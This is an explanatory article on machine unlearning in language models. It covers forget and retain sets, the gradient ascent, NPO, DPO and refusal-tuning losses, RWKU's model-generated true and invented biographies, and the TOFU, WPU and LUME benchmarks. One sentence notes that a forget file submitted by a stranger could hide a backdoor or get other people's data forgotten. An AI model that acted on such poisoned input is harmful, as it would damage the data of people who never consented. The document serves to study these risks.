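# Generated biographies as data for machine unlearning: asking a model to write about a person as if it did not know them

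## What is a forget set, and why does it sometimes have to be written?

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer has, or no longer shows, some chosen knowledge, without retraining it from scratch. For large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, much of the interest comes from privacy. These models learn by predicting text from the web, much of it about real people, and they sometimes repeat it. Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2022) describe two early cases in *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models*. In 2021 the chatbot Iruda drew a lawsuit after it produced real people's home addresses and bank account numbers. OpenAI's GPT-3 gave out the phone number, work address and family members of the editor-in-chief of *MIT Technology Review*.

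A model that has read the only Wikipedia article naming a particular woman may answer questions about her correctly, and she may want it to stop. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) takes a private person like her as the typical case. According to OpenAI's help page *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT*, some privacy laws let people ask the company to stop certain personal information from appearing in ChatGPT's responses, for example because it is inaccurate or excessive. The request form, quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI introduces personal data removal form as ChatGPT faces criticism*, states that a request does not guarantee removal. A company could honour such a request with a filter that blocks answers containing the woman's name, but that would leave the model's knowledge of her intact, whereas unlearning aims to change the model itself.

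The goal is a model that behaves as if it had never read about her. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) defines this formally. Let $D$ be all the training data. The forget set $D_{FG}$ is the part of $D$ that the model should lose, here the Wikipedia article and any copies of it, and the retain set is everything else, $D_{RT} = D \setminus D_{FG}$. The retrained model is the one that training on $D_{RT}$ alone would produce, and unlearning succeeds to the degree that the altered model behaves like it. The altered model may therefore still answer questions about the woman. It might say that it does not know where she was born, or it might guess a plausible town. Either is fine, provided the answer does not draw on the article.

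The main reason not to build the retrained model is the computation it requires. For a model of 2.7 billion parameters, small even in 2022, Jang and colleagues estimate that retraining would take about 3.5 million times as much computation as unlearning, and a company would have to retrain again for each new request. *FIT to Forget* (2026) notes that full retraining is also infeasible when the training corpus is unavailable, as it is for outsiders.

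In everyday use the two terms have loosened. A forget set now means whatever texts or questions researchers use to train the forgetting of a target (here, the person), whether or not the model ever saw those exact words. A retain set means texts or questions on other matters, which serve to protect or to check the rest of the model's knowledge. That rest can lie very close by. Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *RWKU*, a benchmark for forgetting famous people, give the example of Stephen King: a model that forgets him should no longer know who wrote *The Shining*, but should still know who plays Jack Torrance in the film. (They call the training text a "forget corpus" and keep "forget set" for the test questions, which can confuse anyone who reads their paper next to others.)

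### Four ways to train on a forget set

Most methods add two terms together. *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* (2025) gives the general form:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \in D_f}\left[\ell_{\text{forget}}(x;\theta)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{x \in D_r}\left[\ell_{\text{retain}}(x;\theta)\right]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The forget and retain sets are $D_f$ and $D_r$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average. The retain term is often ordinary training on text worth keeping, and some experiments leave it out. The methods differ in the forget term. *On the Hidden Costs of Counterfactual Knowledge Training in LLM Unlearning* (2026) sorts them by whether they lower the probability of the true answer or train the model to give a different answer. Below, $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability the model assigns to a text $y$ after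 a prompt $x$.

Gradient ascent is the plainest. Ordinary training makes the next word of a passage likelier; gradient ascent runs the same procedure backwards on the forget set, so that the passage becomes less likely. It minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{D_{FG}}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

and it needs true passages, ones that state the facts the model should lose. Jang and colleagues, who brought the method to language models, made their 2.7-billion-parameter model forget 32 passages at once, each 200 tokens (words or pieces of words) long. They gave the model the opening of each passage and measured what share of the ten-token runs in its continuation also occurred in the original. The share fell from 70.4% to 1.6%, while average accuracy on nine standard benchmarks barely moved, from 52.3% to 51.9%. Forgetting 128 passages at once did substantial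 damage, though; the same 128 in four rounds of 32 did almost none.

The weakness of gradient ascent is that it has no end point, because the logarithm of a probability has no lower bound. Zhang and colleagues show, for a simple classifier, that an example the model has already forgotten keeps changing the parameters as strongly as before. In their tests on a language model, gradient ascent alone soon drove performance on other tasks to zero, and the model produced gibberish.

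Their remedy is negative preference optimisation (NPO), which compares the model with $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy from before the unlearning:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}}(\theta) = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{D_{FG}}\left[\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

This loss cannot fall below zero. Each passage updates the parameters as in gradient ascent, but with a weight of $2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$, where $r$ is the ratio inside the loss. The weight starts at 1 and shrinks towards 0 as the passage becomes unlikely. With $\beta = 1$, a passage whose probability has dropped to a tenth of its original value has about 18% of its original weight. With $\beta$ close to 0, the weight hardly shrinks and the method reduces to gradient ascent. NPO uses the same true passages.

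It is also half of an older method. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) takes two responses to one prompt, a preferred text $y_w$ and a rejected text $y_l$, and makes the preferred one likelier relative to the other. Let $r_w$ and $r_l$ be the ratio $r$ from above, worked out for the preferred and the rejected text. The loss is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log r_w - \beta \log r_l\right)\right]$$

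The function $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Dropping the $r_w$ term leaves NPO, up to a constant factor. Developers normally use DPO to steer a chatbot towards answers people like. For unlearning, Jin and colleagues use a true description of the person as the rejected text and a made-up one as the preferred text. DPO therefore needs matched pairs, which is why someone would ask a model to invent a life for a person it knows. This may have a serious drawback, since according to *On the Hidden Costs of Counterfactual Knowledge Training in LLM Unlearning*, training a model on false answers tends to do substantially greater damage to unrelated knowledge.

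Refusal tuning avoids falsehood. It needs only questions about the person, each with a reply such as "I do not know the answer", and it is ordinary training on those replies:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RT}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\log \pi_\theta(a_{\text{idk}} \mid q)\right]$$

where $q$ is a question and $a_{\text{idk}}$ the refusal. Maini and colleagues drew on a hundred versions of the refusal and added a retain term, and Jin and colleagues borrowed the hundred refusals.

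How well refusal tuning works depends heavily on how the question is asked. Jin and colleagues score answers with ROUGE-L recall. It takes the longest series of words that a model's answer shares, in order, with a reference answer, and divides its length by that of the reference. If the reference is "Richard Bachman", then "He wrote as Richard Bachman" scores 1 and "Richard Brown" scores 0.5. The scores below are multiplied by 100, as in many papers. Refusal tuning of LLaMA3-Instruct, a model with 8 billion parameters, cut the score on direct questions about the target from 76.4 to 13.4. On fill-in-the-blank sentences about the same people, the score fell only from 85.9 to 72.7, so the model still had most of the knowledge. It also refused more questions on closely related subjects, where its score dropped from 85.3 to 45.6. Maini and colleagues treat ROUGE-L as a stand-in for accuracy, but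 a low score can equally result from a refusal, a wrong answer or gibberish.

### Why somebody has to write the text

Gradient ascent, NPO and DPO all need passages about the woman. Under the formal definition, these come from the training data, which people outside the developer usually cannot access. Jin and colleagues point out that even most openly released models come without their training corpus, so a researcher cannot look up what it contained about anyone. Developers have the corpus, so this reason for writing a forget set mostly does not apply to them.

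Even someone who has the training corpus has to find the right documents in it. Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026), in *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, searched training corpora for the words of songs and books. They found lyrics from *Never Gonna Give You Up* in at least 147 documents of one corpus. Texts that echo the song include a Python file, a newspaper report on a flash mob and a sandwich review. The search caught only exact matches, so it missed paraphrases and translations. A match also does not prove that the model learned anything from the document. Facts about a person are presumably harder to trace, because people seldom repeat them word for word. The search could be short for someone with one Wikipedia article. It is hopeless for the very famous, but Maini and colleagues consider them the least urgent to forget, since their lives are public anyway.

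The argument that applies best to private people is that if the woman has to send the company a file of the facts she wants gone, she discloses them a second time. Jin and colleagues call this "secondary information leakage". Newatia, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) add in *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* that organisations often process deletion requests in batches, and so keep the data for months after she has asked them to delete it. The file is also a risk to the company. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *From Anchors to Supervision* that the company cannot easily check a file from a stranger, who might include other people's data and have it forgotten without their consent, or hide a backdoor in the text.

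Newatia and colleagues offer an alternative to writing new text. They save one gradient (the direction in which the whole training set pushes the parameters) at the end of training, and later subtract the retain set's share to estimate what the deleted data contributed. But only the organisation that trained the model can have saved that gradient. Neither a saved gradient nor a secure upload solves another problem for the woman. As Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) observe in *Confess What You Know*, she can list what she wants deleted but cannot see which of it the model has memorised.

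The model, however, can write about her. Jin and colleagues start with only the model and a target, and have the model write the forget set. When told that it knows the person well, the model writes a factual biography. Gradient ascent and NPO train on these biographies, including their errors. The model also writes an invented biography when told that it does not know the person at all, and DPO contrasts this with the factual one. For refusal tuning, it writes questions. Li and colleagues also need only a name or a short description from the requester. *From Domains to Instances* (2026) likewise prefers the target model (the one that is to forget) over an outside generator, on the grounds that its text will fit what that model knows.

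Such text can go wrong in at least three ways, and a biography of Stephen King printed by Jin and colleagues shows all three. It dates the novel *Carrie* to 1973, but the book came out in 1974, so gradient ascent on that sentence would lower the model's probability for a wrong date. The biography opens with "That game is afoot!", which is unlike the style of an encyclopedia or a newspaper, and a model that loses a fact in one style may keep it in another. It also names King's parents and his wife, though nobody asked about them. Those names are public, but a private person's generated biography could put her relatives' names into a new file or attach false claims to them.

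### From memorised passages to tests of the forget set

Early work already had the text to be forgotten. In 2022, Jang and colleagues drew their passages from a published list of 15,000 that attackers could extract fairly easily from models, so they knew exactly which words to remove. In 2023, Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich tried to make a model forget J. K. Rowling's novels in "Who's Harry Potter?", and could train on the novels themselves. In January 2024, Maini and colleagues named finding a forget set as one of two major challenges of real-world unlearning, but chose to work on the other, using invented authors whose data they controlled. In June 2024, Jin and colleagues used 200 real people as targets, with no forget set. By 2025 the idea of writing a forget set had spread beyond people, and *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* has a language model write textbook-style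 forget sets for whole subjects.

Several 2026 studies examine the quality of forget sets. Jha and colleagues used a standard search method to gather a forget set for songs and books, then trained six models on it with a variant of NPO. On average, the number of passages the models could reproduce fell by 21.4% for the works targeted for removal and by 23.4% for other works. When the researchers used the test passages themselves as the forget set, they almost eliminated the targeted text but also suppressed much of the rest, so having the exact text is not enough to remove only the targeted works.

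Kim and colleagues taught a model ten facts about each of 20 fictitious authors, then ran gradient ascent on five of the ten. The other five faded no faster than facts about unrelated authors, which means that facts missing from a biography stay in the model's memory. In another run, they added five facts per author that the model had never learned. These contributed little to the forgetting and did extra harm to everything else. For gradient ascent, a detail that a model invents while writing a supposedly factual biography is also a fact it never learned.

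## How does a model write the true and the invented biography?

Jin and colleagues give a researcher only a person's name and the original model, with no passages to forget or preserve. They deliberately leave out the retain set, the passages to preserve, because it is usually a tiny sample of the training data and any bias in it can shift how the model behaves. Their training losses therefore have a forget term but no retain term, so nothing in the training itself protects the rest of the model's knowledge.

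### Two hundred famous people

Jin and colleagues took their targets from a YouGov ranking of the most famous people of all time. They linked the names to Wikipedia, sorted them by page views and kept the top 200, among them Stephen King, Taylor Swift and Warren Buffett. They wanted people whom all the mainstream open models had learned about, so that they could use one list for many models. To check this, they measured how well three models (Phi-2, LLaMA2 and LLaMA3) could reproduce Wikipedia text about the 200. The models reproduced this text better than text from little-read Wikipedia pages, pages too recent for their training data, or C4, a common web-text training corpus.

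The woman with a single Wikipedia article is in the same position as those little-read pages. A model can recall much less about her than about King and probably guesses more of her biography, so we can't infer much about her case from success with the 200.

GPT-4 wrote the test questions from Wikipedia passages, not from the generated biographies. The researchers kept only the questions that LLaMA3 could answer, then checked them by hand. Each target has on average about 16 fill-in-the-blank sentences, 14 direct questions and 35 adversarial ones, which use tricks such as role play or a switch to Spanish to get the answer. One question about King is which school he attended before Lisbon High School. The answer is Durham Elementary School, which a short biography is unlikely to mention, and a fact missing from the forget set tends to survive unlearning, as Kim and colleagues found with gradient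 ascent.

### Three prompts

The prompts for the true and invented biographies differ in how the system message (standing instructions that precede the user's request) describes the model and in the verb of the request.

| Text | System message | Request |
|---|---|---|
| Factual biography | "You know Stephen King very well." | "Please write a short biography of Stephen King." |
| Invented biography | "You don't know Stephen King at all." | "Please make up a short biography of Stephen King." |
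| Question | none | A question about King, based on what the model knows about him |

All three prompts also have a slot for an introduction. Jin and colleagues don't give its wording, but they usually add a brief description to a target's name to avoid ambiguity, and the introduction presumably serves the same purpose. It is harmless in the prompt for the factual biography but makes the prompt for the invented one slightly contradictory. The model might read that King is an American author, then that it does not know King at all, and then have to make up his life, so the invented King may well remain an American author.

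The two biography prompts also have a slot for the first few words of the model's answer. A chat model continues whatever text comes before it, including the start of its own answer, so a researcher can use this slot to choose how the answer begins. This makes refusals less likely, because the model is already in the middle of answering, and different openings produce different texts. A forced opening would also explain the King biography that starts "That game is afoot!" The usual phrase is "The game is afoot", but a model that had to begin with "That game" would have few better ways to continue. If so, some of the odd style in these biographies comes from the prompt and has little to do with how the model would normally write about King.

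The model gets the same prompt many times for each person. The printed biographies of King are numbered 0 and 1, and number 0 stops mid-sentence, presumably at a length limit. The paper's appendix on data preparation doesn't give the total number of biographies, and later papers that use the data report different sizes. *SHRED* (2026), which proposes an unlearning method that needs no retain set, lists 4,000 biographies of about 500 tokens each, or 20 per person. *GONE* (2026), which trains on the released pairs, sometimes cuts them to 5,000 to save time, so there must be more than 25 per person. The two papers may have used different parts of the release.

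Some of the generated questions are repetitive or rest on a false premise. Of the six that Jin and colleagues print for King, three have the same answer, a fictional town in Maine. Another asks which of his novels became a 1986 film "loosely based on" *Richard III*, but there is no such film. A false premise does less harm in refusal tuning than an error in a biography would, because "I'm not sure" is a good answer to a question about a nonexistent film, though learning to give that answer removes no knowledge from the model.

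### Which text goes to which method

Jin and colleagues released separate sets of generated biographies and questions for two models, LLaMA3-Instruct and the smaller Phi-3 Mini (3.8 billion parameters). One script generates the biographies and another generates the questions.

| Method | Training text | Effect of training |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | Factual biographies | Makes them less likely |
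| NPO | Factual biographies | Makes them less likely, with a weight that shrinks |
| DPO | A factual and an invented biography in each pair | Makes the invented one likelier relative to the factual one |
| Refusal tuning | Questions, each with an "I don't know" reply | Makes the reply likelier |

In the main experiment, Jin and colleagues made a fresh copy of the model forget each person separately and averaged the results over 100 of the 200 targets. Each method made three passes over its training text. For each method, they searched for a learning rate (the size of the updates) between $10^{-8}$ and $10^{-5}$. With no retain term, a small learning rate and a short run are the main limits on damage, so a comparison between two methods depends partly on the learning rate chosen for each.

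The factual biographies work as a forget set. When training could change all the parameters, NPO lowered LLaMA3's average ROUGE-L score on all three types of question about the targets from 79.6 to 26.2 out of 100, and gradient ascent lowered it to 41.9. On Phi-3, the score fell from 51.8 to 23.8 with NPO and to 21.6 with gradient ascent, but refusal tuning left it at 51.7. For comparison, the researchers also ran gradient ascent on Wikipedia text. This removed about as much from LLaMA3 as gradient ascent on the model's own biographies, but did more damage to related knowledge.

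Forgetting depends heavily on which parameters are trained. LoRA needs less computation because it freezes the original parameters and trains a small set of added ones, but with it NPO lowered LLaMA3's score only to 69.7. In a separate experiment, Jin and colleagues trained four neighbouring layers of LLaMA3 at a time and froze the others. Training the early layers gave the best forgetting without harming related knowledge. They suggest that this training may distort the meaning of words connected with the person, or that the early layers store more of the facts.

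Forgetting several people at once is harder. The researchers tried groups of 10 to 50, with two passes through the text and smaller learning rates. Gradient ascent began to severely damage the model at 30 people. Refusal tuning worked best, which is unsurprising because it resembles the ordinary training that teaches a chatbot to follow instructions.

### One pair, worked through

For a single pair, and without the constant factor $1/\beta$, which only changes the scale, the DPO loss given earlier is

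$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log r_w - \beta \log r_l\right)$$

The ratio $r_w$ is the invented biography's probability under the model divided by its probability under the frozen copy, and $r_l$ is the same ratio for the factual biography.

Suppose the prompt asks for a short biography of Stephen King. The factual biography might read, "Stephen King is an American author from Portland, Maine. He published his first novel, *Carrie*, in 1974." An invented one, made up for this illustration, might read, "Stephen King is an American author from Tucson, Arizona. He published his first novel, *The Copper Heron*, in 1981." The log-probabilities below are also made up, and $\beta = 0.1$. Each log-probability is the sum over all tokens in the text, and a value closer to zero means the text is more likely.

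| | Before training | After some training |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of the invented biography | −40 | −35 |
| Log-probability of the factual biography | −20 | −25 |
| $\log r_w$ | 0 | 5 |
| $\log r_l$ | 0 | −5 |
| DPO loss | 0.693 | 0.313 |

Before training, the model and its frozen copy are identical, so both ratios are 1 and the loss is $-\log\sigma(0) = \log 2 \approx 0.693$. After training, the bracket equals $0.1 \times 5 - 0.1 \times (-5) = 1$, and the loss falls by more than half to $-\log\sigma(1) \approx 0.313$. Yet the model still assigns the true biography a log-probability of −25 and the invented one −35, which makes the true one $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times more probable. This can happen because DPO rewards a shift away from the frozen copy, and even a large shift can leave the original preference in place.

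The DPO loss depends only on the difference between $\log r_w$ and $\log r_l$. If the log-probability of the factual biography fell to −30 and that of the invented one stayed at −40, the loss would again be 0.313, though the model would have learned nothing about Tucson. The loss would also be 0.313 if both biographies became less likely, with the factual one at −35 and the invented one at −45. A falling loss therefore does not show that the model has become more likely to write the invented biography.

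Both texts open with the same seven words, "Stephen King is an American author from". These words follow the same prompt, so they add the same amount to $\log r_w$ and $\log r_l$ and cancel out of the DPO loss. If the introduction leads the model to begin both biographies with King's profession, DPO does not train it to forget that he is an author. Gradient ascent and NPO use only the factual text, so they do make those words less likely.

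Real biographies are much longer than two sentences, which makes the loss easier to reduce. Over 500 tokens, the loss drops from 0.693 to 0.313 if the probability of each token rises by only about 1% in the invented text and falls by about 1% in the factual one. The formula doesn't direct the change to birthplaces and dates. If the invented biographies are chattier than the factual ones, the model can lower the loss by becoming chattier.

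Jin and colleagues' printed formula closes a bracket too early, which leaves the term for the true biography outside $\log\sigma$. This is almost certainly a misprint. Taken literally, the formula would define a different method, with a loss of $-\log\sigma(0.5) - 0.5 \approx -0.026$ in the example. That loss would keep falling without limit as the true biography became less likely, which is a known problem with gradient ascent.

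### Making things up is not the same as not knowing

A person who had never heard of Stephen King would normally say so if asked for his biography. The line "You don't know Stephen King at all" suggests that answer, but the instruction to make up a biography rules it out. The model must instead write a confident but entirely false account of his life, with dates and places.

That differs from the ideal of the retrained model, which would either answer "I don't know" or guess. If it guessed King's birthplace, it would spread its probability over a great many towns and give Tucson a tiny share. An invented biography names Tucson, and DPO raises that town's probability only because the model happened to generate it. With many invented biographies per person, the towns may vary, which brings the result a little closer to the retrained model's spread of guesses, but each biography still states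 one town as a fact.

One of the test questions shows the two behaviours side by side. It leaves a blank for the title of a film that Marlon Brando directed and starred in in 1961, which is *One-Eyed Jacks*. Jin and colleagues also tried in-context unlearning, a method with no training, in which LLaMA3 merely reads an instruction to answer "as if you never knew about it". It replied that it was not familiar with that information. After DPO, the model filled in *A Streetcar Named Desire*, which came out ten years earlier and had a different director. (After refusal tuning it gave the right title.)

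Representation engineering uses the same contrast between knowing and not knowing, but it needs no biographies. The researchers recorded the model's internal activations under two prompts. One told the model that it did not know the person and was free to fabricate, and the other told it that it knew the person very well and should be accurate. They then used the difference between the two sets of activations to steer the model while it answered questions. LLaMA3's score on the targets fell from 79.6 to 34.8, but its score on TriviaQA, a general knowledge quiz, also fell, from 53.5 to 17.9. The drop on TriviaQA may mean that the difference captured a general readiness to fabricate more than ignorance of one person. This is weak evidence, since forceful changes to a model's activations can do damage for other reasons.

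### Later uses of the recipe and its data

Several later studies train on the RWKU data without generating anything new. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) describes RWKU's forget set as repetitive, so it omits the paraphrases of each fact that its method normally trains on. After unlearning ten people, the model answered 6.1% of direct questions about them correctly. With twenty people and the same settings, it answered 16.9% correctly. *GONE* adds a retain set of 3,000 examples, all drawn from RWKU's own tests of general ability. This choice is questionable because training on some of the test material may inflate the model's scores on those tests.

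*RULE* (2025) reuses the questions for refusal training and has GPT-4o-mini turn them into fill-in-the-blank prompts. This targets a weakness of refusal tuning in RWKU, where the model declined direct questions but still filled in the blanks.

*On the Hidden Costs of Counterfactual Knowledge Training in LLM Unlearning* keeps RWKU's targets and training sets and extends the benchmark under the name RWKU+. In the original method, the model invents each biography separately, so King may come from Tucson in one and Leeds in the next. The paper instead has a model alter a list of true facts about the person all together, so that a new birthplace gets a matching country. A model then writes 500 passages that follow the altered list, and a text search removes any that stray from it.

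Not every paper that reports results on RWKU uses generated text. *RepSelect* (Sondej, Yang and Mahdi, 2026) used the benchmark's 801 original passages about the first ten people as its forget set, and the passages about the next ten as its retain set. Its forgetting scores therefore don't measure the effect of generated biographies, and they aren't directly comparable with the scores from *SHRED*, which used different training data.

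Kim and colleagues question the biography format, arguing that running text makes it hard to isolate the facts that the model has memorised. Their alternative also relies only on the target model, but it splits the model's output into single claims, such as that a person studied economics at a certain university. It then prompts the model repeatedly for further details and keeps a claim only if it appears consistently across several samples. They compared the resulting forget set with others, including one in the style of RWKU, and report that theirs did less harm to the model's other abilities. The consistency check does not remove every error. If the model always gives the same wrong date, the date stays in the forget set. Kim and colleagues want it there because they consider a stable mistake part of what the model has memorised.

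## What control data is needed, and why do some experiments invent the person?

When Jin and colleagues trained LLaMA3 on biographies it had written, gradient ascent and DPO both lowered its average score on questions about the targets to 41.9. But its score on neighbouring facts, such as who plays Jack Torrance in *The Shining*, fell from 90.7 to 79.0 with gradient ascent and to 55.2 with DPO. This difference would not have been visible from questions about the targets alone. An unlearning experiment therefore also needs questions about neighbouring facts, about people unconnected to the target, and about general ability.

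Tests of general ability are easy to run but not very sensitive. LLaMA3 scored 65.7 on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, before unlearning, and between 63.6 and 65.6 after each of the twelve treatments Jin and colleagues tried. After the same treatments, its score on neighbouring facts ranged from 42.6 to 86.7. Reporting only MMLU could make a method look harmless when the model had lost half of what it knew about the target's surroundings.

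Maini and colleagues found that unlearning did less damage to knowledge that was less closely related to what the model was made to forget. They used gradient difference to make a model forget ten invented authors. This method combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on a retain set. Scores fell sharply on the other invented authors, less on real authors and hardly at all on facts about the world.

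### Choosing neighbours and filtering questions

To find neighbouring facts, Jin and colleagues follow the links on each target's Wikipedia page. They filter the linked subjects by popularity and with GPT-4's help, then produce questions about them much as they did for the targets. This gives 11,379 neighbour questions, compared with 13,131 about the targets.

A question about a subject linked from the target's page can still test knowledge of the target. Stephen King's page links to his wife, Tabitha, but a question about whom she married asks for a fact about him. A method that had successfully removed the model's knowledge of King would lose marks on it. *Revisiting Who's Harry Potter* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) guards against this by telling GPT-4 that a question about a linked subject must not depend on knowledge of the target.

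Their dataset, WPU (Wikipedia Person Unlearning), is also much closer to the case of the woman with one article. They built it to test a method that swaps the target's name for other names, and they left out anyone whose page had 2,000 or more views a month. One of the 100 people who remain is Wilhelm Wattenbach, a German historian born in Rantzau. The model should forget that he was a professor of history in Berlin but still know that Rantzau is in Holstein. WPU has three sets of questions:

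| Set | Questions | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Forget | 476 | The 100 targets |
| Hard-retain | 1,826 | Subjects that the targets' pages link to |
| General-retain | 493 | 100 of the most-viewed people on Wikipedia |

GPT-4 wrote 20 forget questions per person from the Wikipedia page. Liu and colleagues then asked Llama-2-7b-chat these questions without the page, kept those whose answers scored above 0.7 on ROUGE-L, and dropped anyone with fewer than four questions left. On average, fewer than five of the 20 remained. So the model could answer only about a quarter of the questions, even for obscure people it knows comparatively well.

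The filter removes facts the model never knew, since nobody can measure whether it forgot them. But it works only for the model used to do the filtering. Jin and colleagues filtered with LLaMA3, so much of their Phi-3 test concerns facts that Phi-3 could not produce even before unlearning.

A model can also answer some forget questions correctly by guessing. One that had never read about Wilhelm Wattenbach could infer from his name that he was probably German. The retrained model would make the same guess, so the right score on the forget questions after unlearning is somewhat above zero, and with real people it is hard to say how far above.

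Control data can also be used in training, where its style matters. If the forget set consists of encyclopedia prose and the retain set of chat, the model can lower its loss by getting worse at encyclopedia prose in general. Sondej and colleagues avoid this by taking both sets from RWKU's passages, so the two match in style and topic but differ in whom they describe. The retain set has 658 passages about ten people, and they hold back 64 of those passages for testing.

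However, their check for collateral forgetting consists of 275 questions about those same ten retained people. Because training protected the model's knowledge of these people, the questions may miss damage to its knowledge of people whom training did not cover. Sondej and colleagues partly address this gap by stopping every method once the model's predictions on ordinary Wikipedia text have shifted by a fixed amount.

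### People who never existed

The retrained model would show how well someone who had never read about Wattenbach guesses his birthplace, but for a real person it is too expensive to build. Maini and colleagues get round this by inventing the people. Their benchmark, TOFU, works in four steps:

1. GPT-4 writes 20 questions and answers about each of 200 authors who do not exist.
2. The researchers fine-tune a model on all 4,000 pairs, in five passes. For Llama-2-7B, this raises the ROUGE-L score on the answers from 0.36 to 0.98.
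3. They make this model forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors.
4. They take the original Llama-2-7B again and fine-tune it on the remaining authors only.

The model from the fourth step is the retrained model. Producing it takes one short fine-tuning run, because the long pretraining contained nothing about the 200 authors, so nobody has to repeat it. The researchers also know every sentence from which the model learned about an author. Kim and colleagues use these sentences to check whether the claims their method extracts from a model are ones it learned.

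All this depends on the invented authors being new to the model, but the ones GPT-4 produced were often alike. In a trial with 50 authors and a simple prompt, most were born between 1970 and 1980, many of them in August and very many in 1975. Their book titles were full of "echoes", "shadows", "tides" and "whispers", and none of the books was self-help. Nearly all the authors had gone to university and wrote in a "magical" style. A model could answer questions about such people quite well from the patterns in GPT-4's output. For the final version, Maini and colleagues fixed each author's birthplace, birth year, gender, genre and parents' occupations in advance, and took words for the book titles from a database of real books.

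The trial is also relevant to invented biographies of real people. The RWKU prompt specifies no details of the life the model should make up, so the invented lives may well resemble one another.

### Forget quality

TOFU compares the unlearned model with the retrained one through a measure that Maini and colleagues call the truth ratio. For each question, GPT-4 writes a paraphrase $\tilde{a}$ of the true answer and five false answers $\hat{a}$ of the same form. One question asks for the genre of Carmen Montenegro, whose true answer is historical fiction and one of whose false answers is romance. The ratio is

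$$R_{\text{truth}} = \frac{\frac{1}{5}\sum_{\hat{a}} P(\hat{a} \mid q)^{1/|\hat{a}|}}{P(\tilde{a} \mid q)^{1/|\tilde{a}|}}$$

where the exponents correct for the length of each answer. If the model gives the true answer a corrected probability of 0.4 and the false ones 0.1 on average, the ratio is 0.25, and the model evidently favours the truth. A model that knows nothing about Montenegro should come out nearer to 1. It need not be exactly 1, because some false answers sound more plausible than others. For this reason Maini and colleagues set no target value and ask whether the two models have the same spread of ratios over all the forget questions.

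The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test answers that question. Suppose there were only five forget questions, with these made-up ratios in ascending order:

| Model | Truth ratios |
|---|---|
| Retrained | 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.1, 1.2 |
| Unlearned | 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 1.0, 1.3 |

For every value $x$, the test compares the share of each model's ratios that are no larger than $x$, and takes the largest difference, $D$. At $x = 0.5$ the share is three fifths for the unlearned model and zero for the retrained one. No other value gives a bigger gap, so $D = 0.6$. The test then turns $D$ into a p-value, which is roughly the chance of seeing so large a gap if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. With $n$ questions for each model, the formula that Maini and colleagues give simplifies to

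$$p = 2e^{-nD^2}$$

The forget quality is this p-value, capped at 1. Here it is $2e^{-1.8} \approx 0.33$, so five questions are too few to tell the models apart, even though one of them has clearly retained three answers. With 400 questions and the same gap, $p$ would be below $10^{-60}$.

The bar therefore rises with the number of people to forget. By convention, a p-value below 0.05 means that the two models differ, and the formula gives the largest gap that escapes this verdict:

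| Authors to forget | Questions | Largest gap that passes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 200 | 0.14 |
| 20 | 400 | 0.10 |

A forget quality of 0.2 for two authors is not equivalent to 0.2 for twenty, so papers that compare the two scores directly can mislead.

The test gives sensible results at the extremes. Llama-2-7B fine-tuned on all 200 authors, with no unlearning, scores $2.4 \times 10^{-19}$ on the questions about twenty of them. Retrained models with different retain sets score between 0.77 and 0.99 when compared with one another. None of the four basic methods in the paper reached 0.05 when forgetting two authors, where that is easiest. Some did with larger forget sets, but by then the models were close to unusable.

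A model that produces random words gives true and false answers similar, tiny probabilities, so its truth ratios can look just like those of a model that never learned about the authors. Forget quality therefore means little without a second score, which Maini and colleagues call model utility. This is the harmonic mean of nine measurements on the retained authors, real authors and world facts, so one very low score lowers the result sharply. Eight scores of 0.9 and one of 0.05 have an ordinary average of 0.81 but a harmonic mean of 0.31.

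### Invented addresses and phone numbers

People are more likely to ask a company to forget their home address than the genre of their novels, but researchers could not ethically publish a benchmark of real addresses. *LUME* (Ramakrishna, Wan and colleagues, 2025) instead uses simple rules to invent personal details. Each invented person gets a random name, a date of birth between 1964 and 1991, ten random digits as a phone number, and an email address based on the name. The social security number begins with 900, which no real one does. The home address combines a street in one American state with a city and postcode in another. Mixtral, an open model from the French company Mistral, then writes a short biography that contains all these details.

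When rules generate the facts and a model writes only the prose, the researchers know the correct answers whatever the model writes. In the paper's sample, the prompt gives Jon Smith's birth date as 1/2/1989 and his home address as New York City. Mixtral's text places him in New York City "on the first of February in 1989". It apparently mistook his current address for his birthplace and read the American month-first date as day-first. The test questions are built from templates and the original details, so such an error doesn't affect the answer key. However, the model being tested trains on the biography, so it can still memorize the error.

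LUME has 405 such biographies, 393 short stories by Mixtral and 589 real biographies from Wikipedia. Mixtral writes the questions for the stories and the real biographies, and the researchers accept a question only if three models each answer it correctly when given the document. One of the three is Mixtral and the other two come from different companies, so the check is stricter than Mixtral's approval alone. It shows only that the document contains the answer. Whether the target model can answer without the document depends on the fine-tuning, in which two versions of the open model OLMo memorised the documents.

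TOFU's main advantage is that leaving its invented people out of fine-tuning gives a model that has never read about them. The real biographies lack this advantage because they come from OLMo's own pretraining data.

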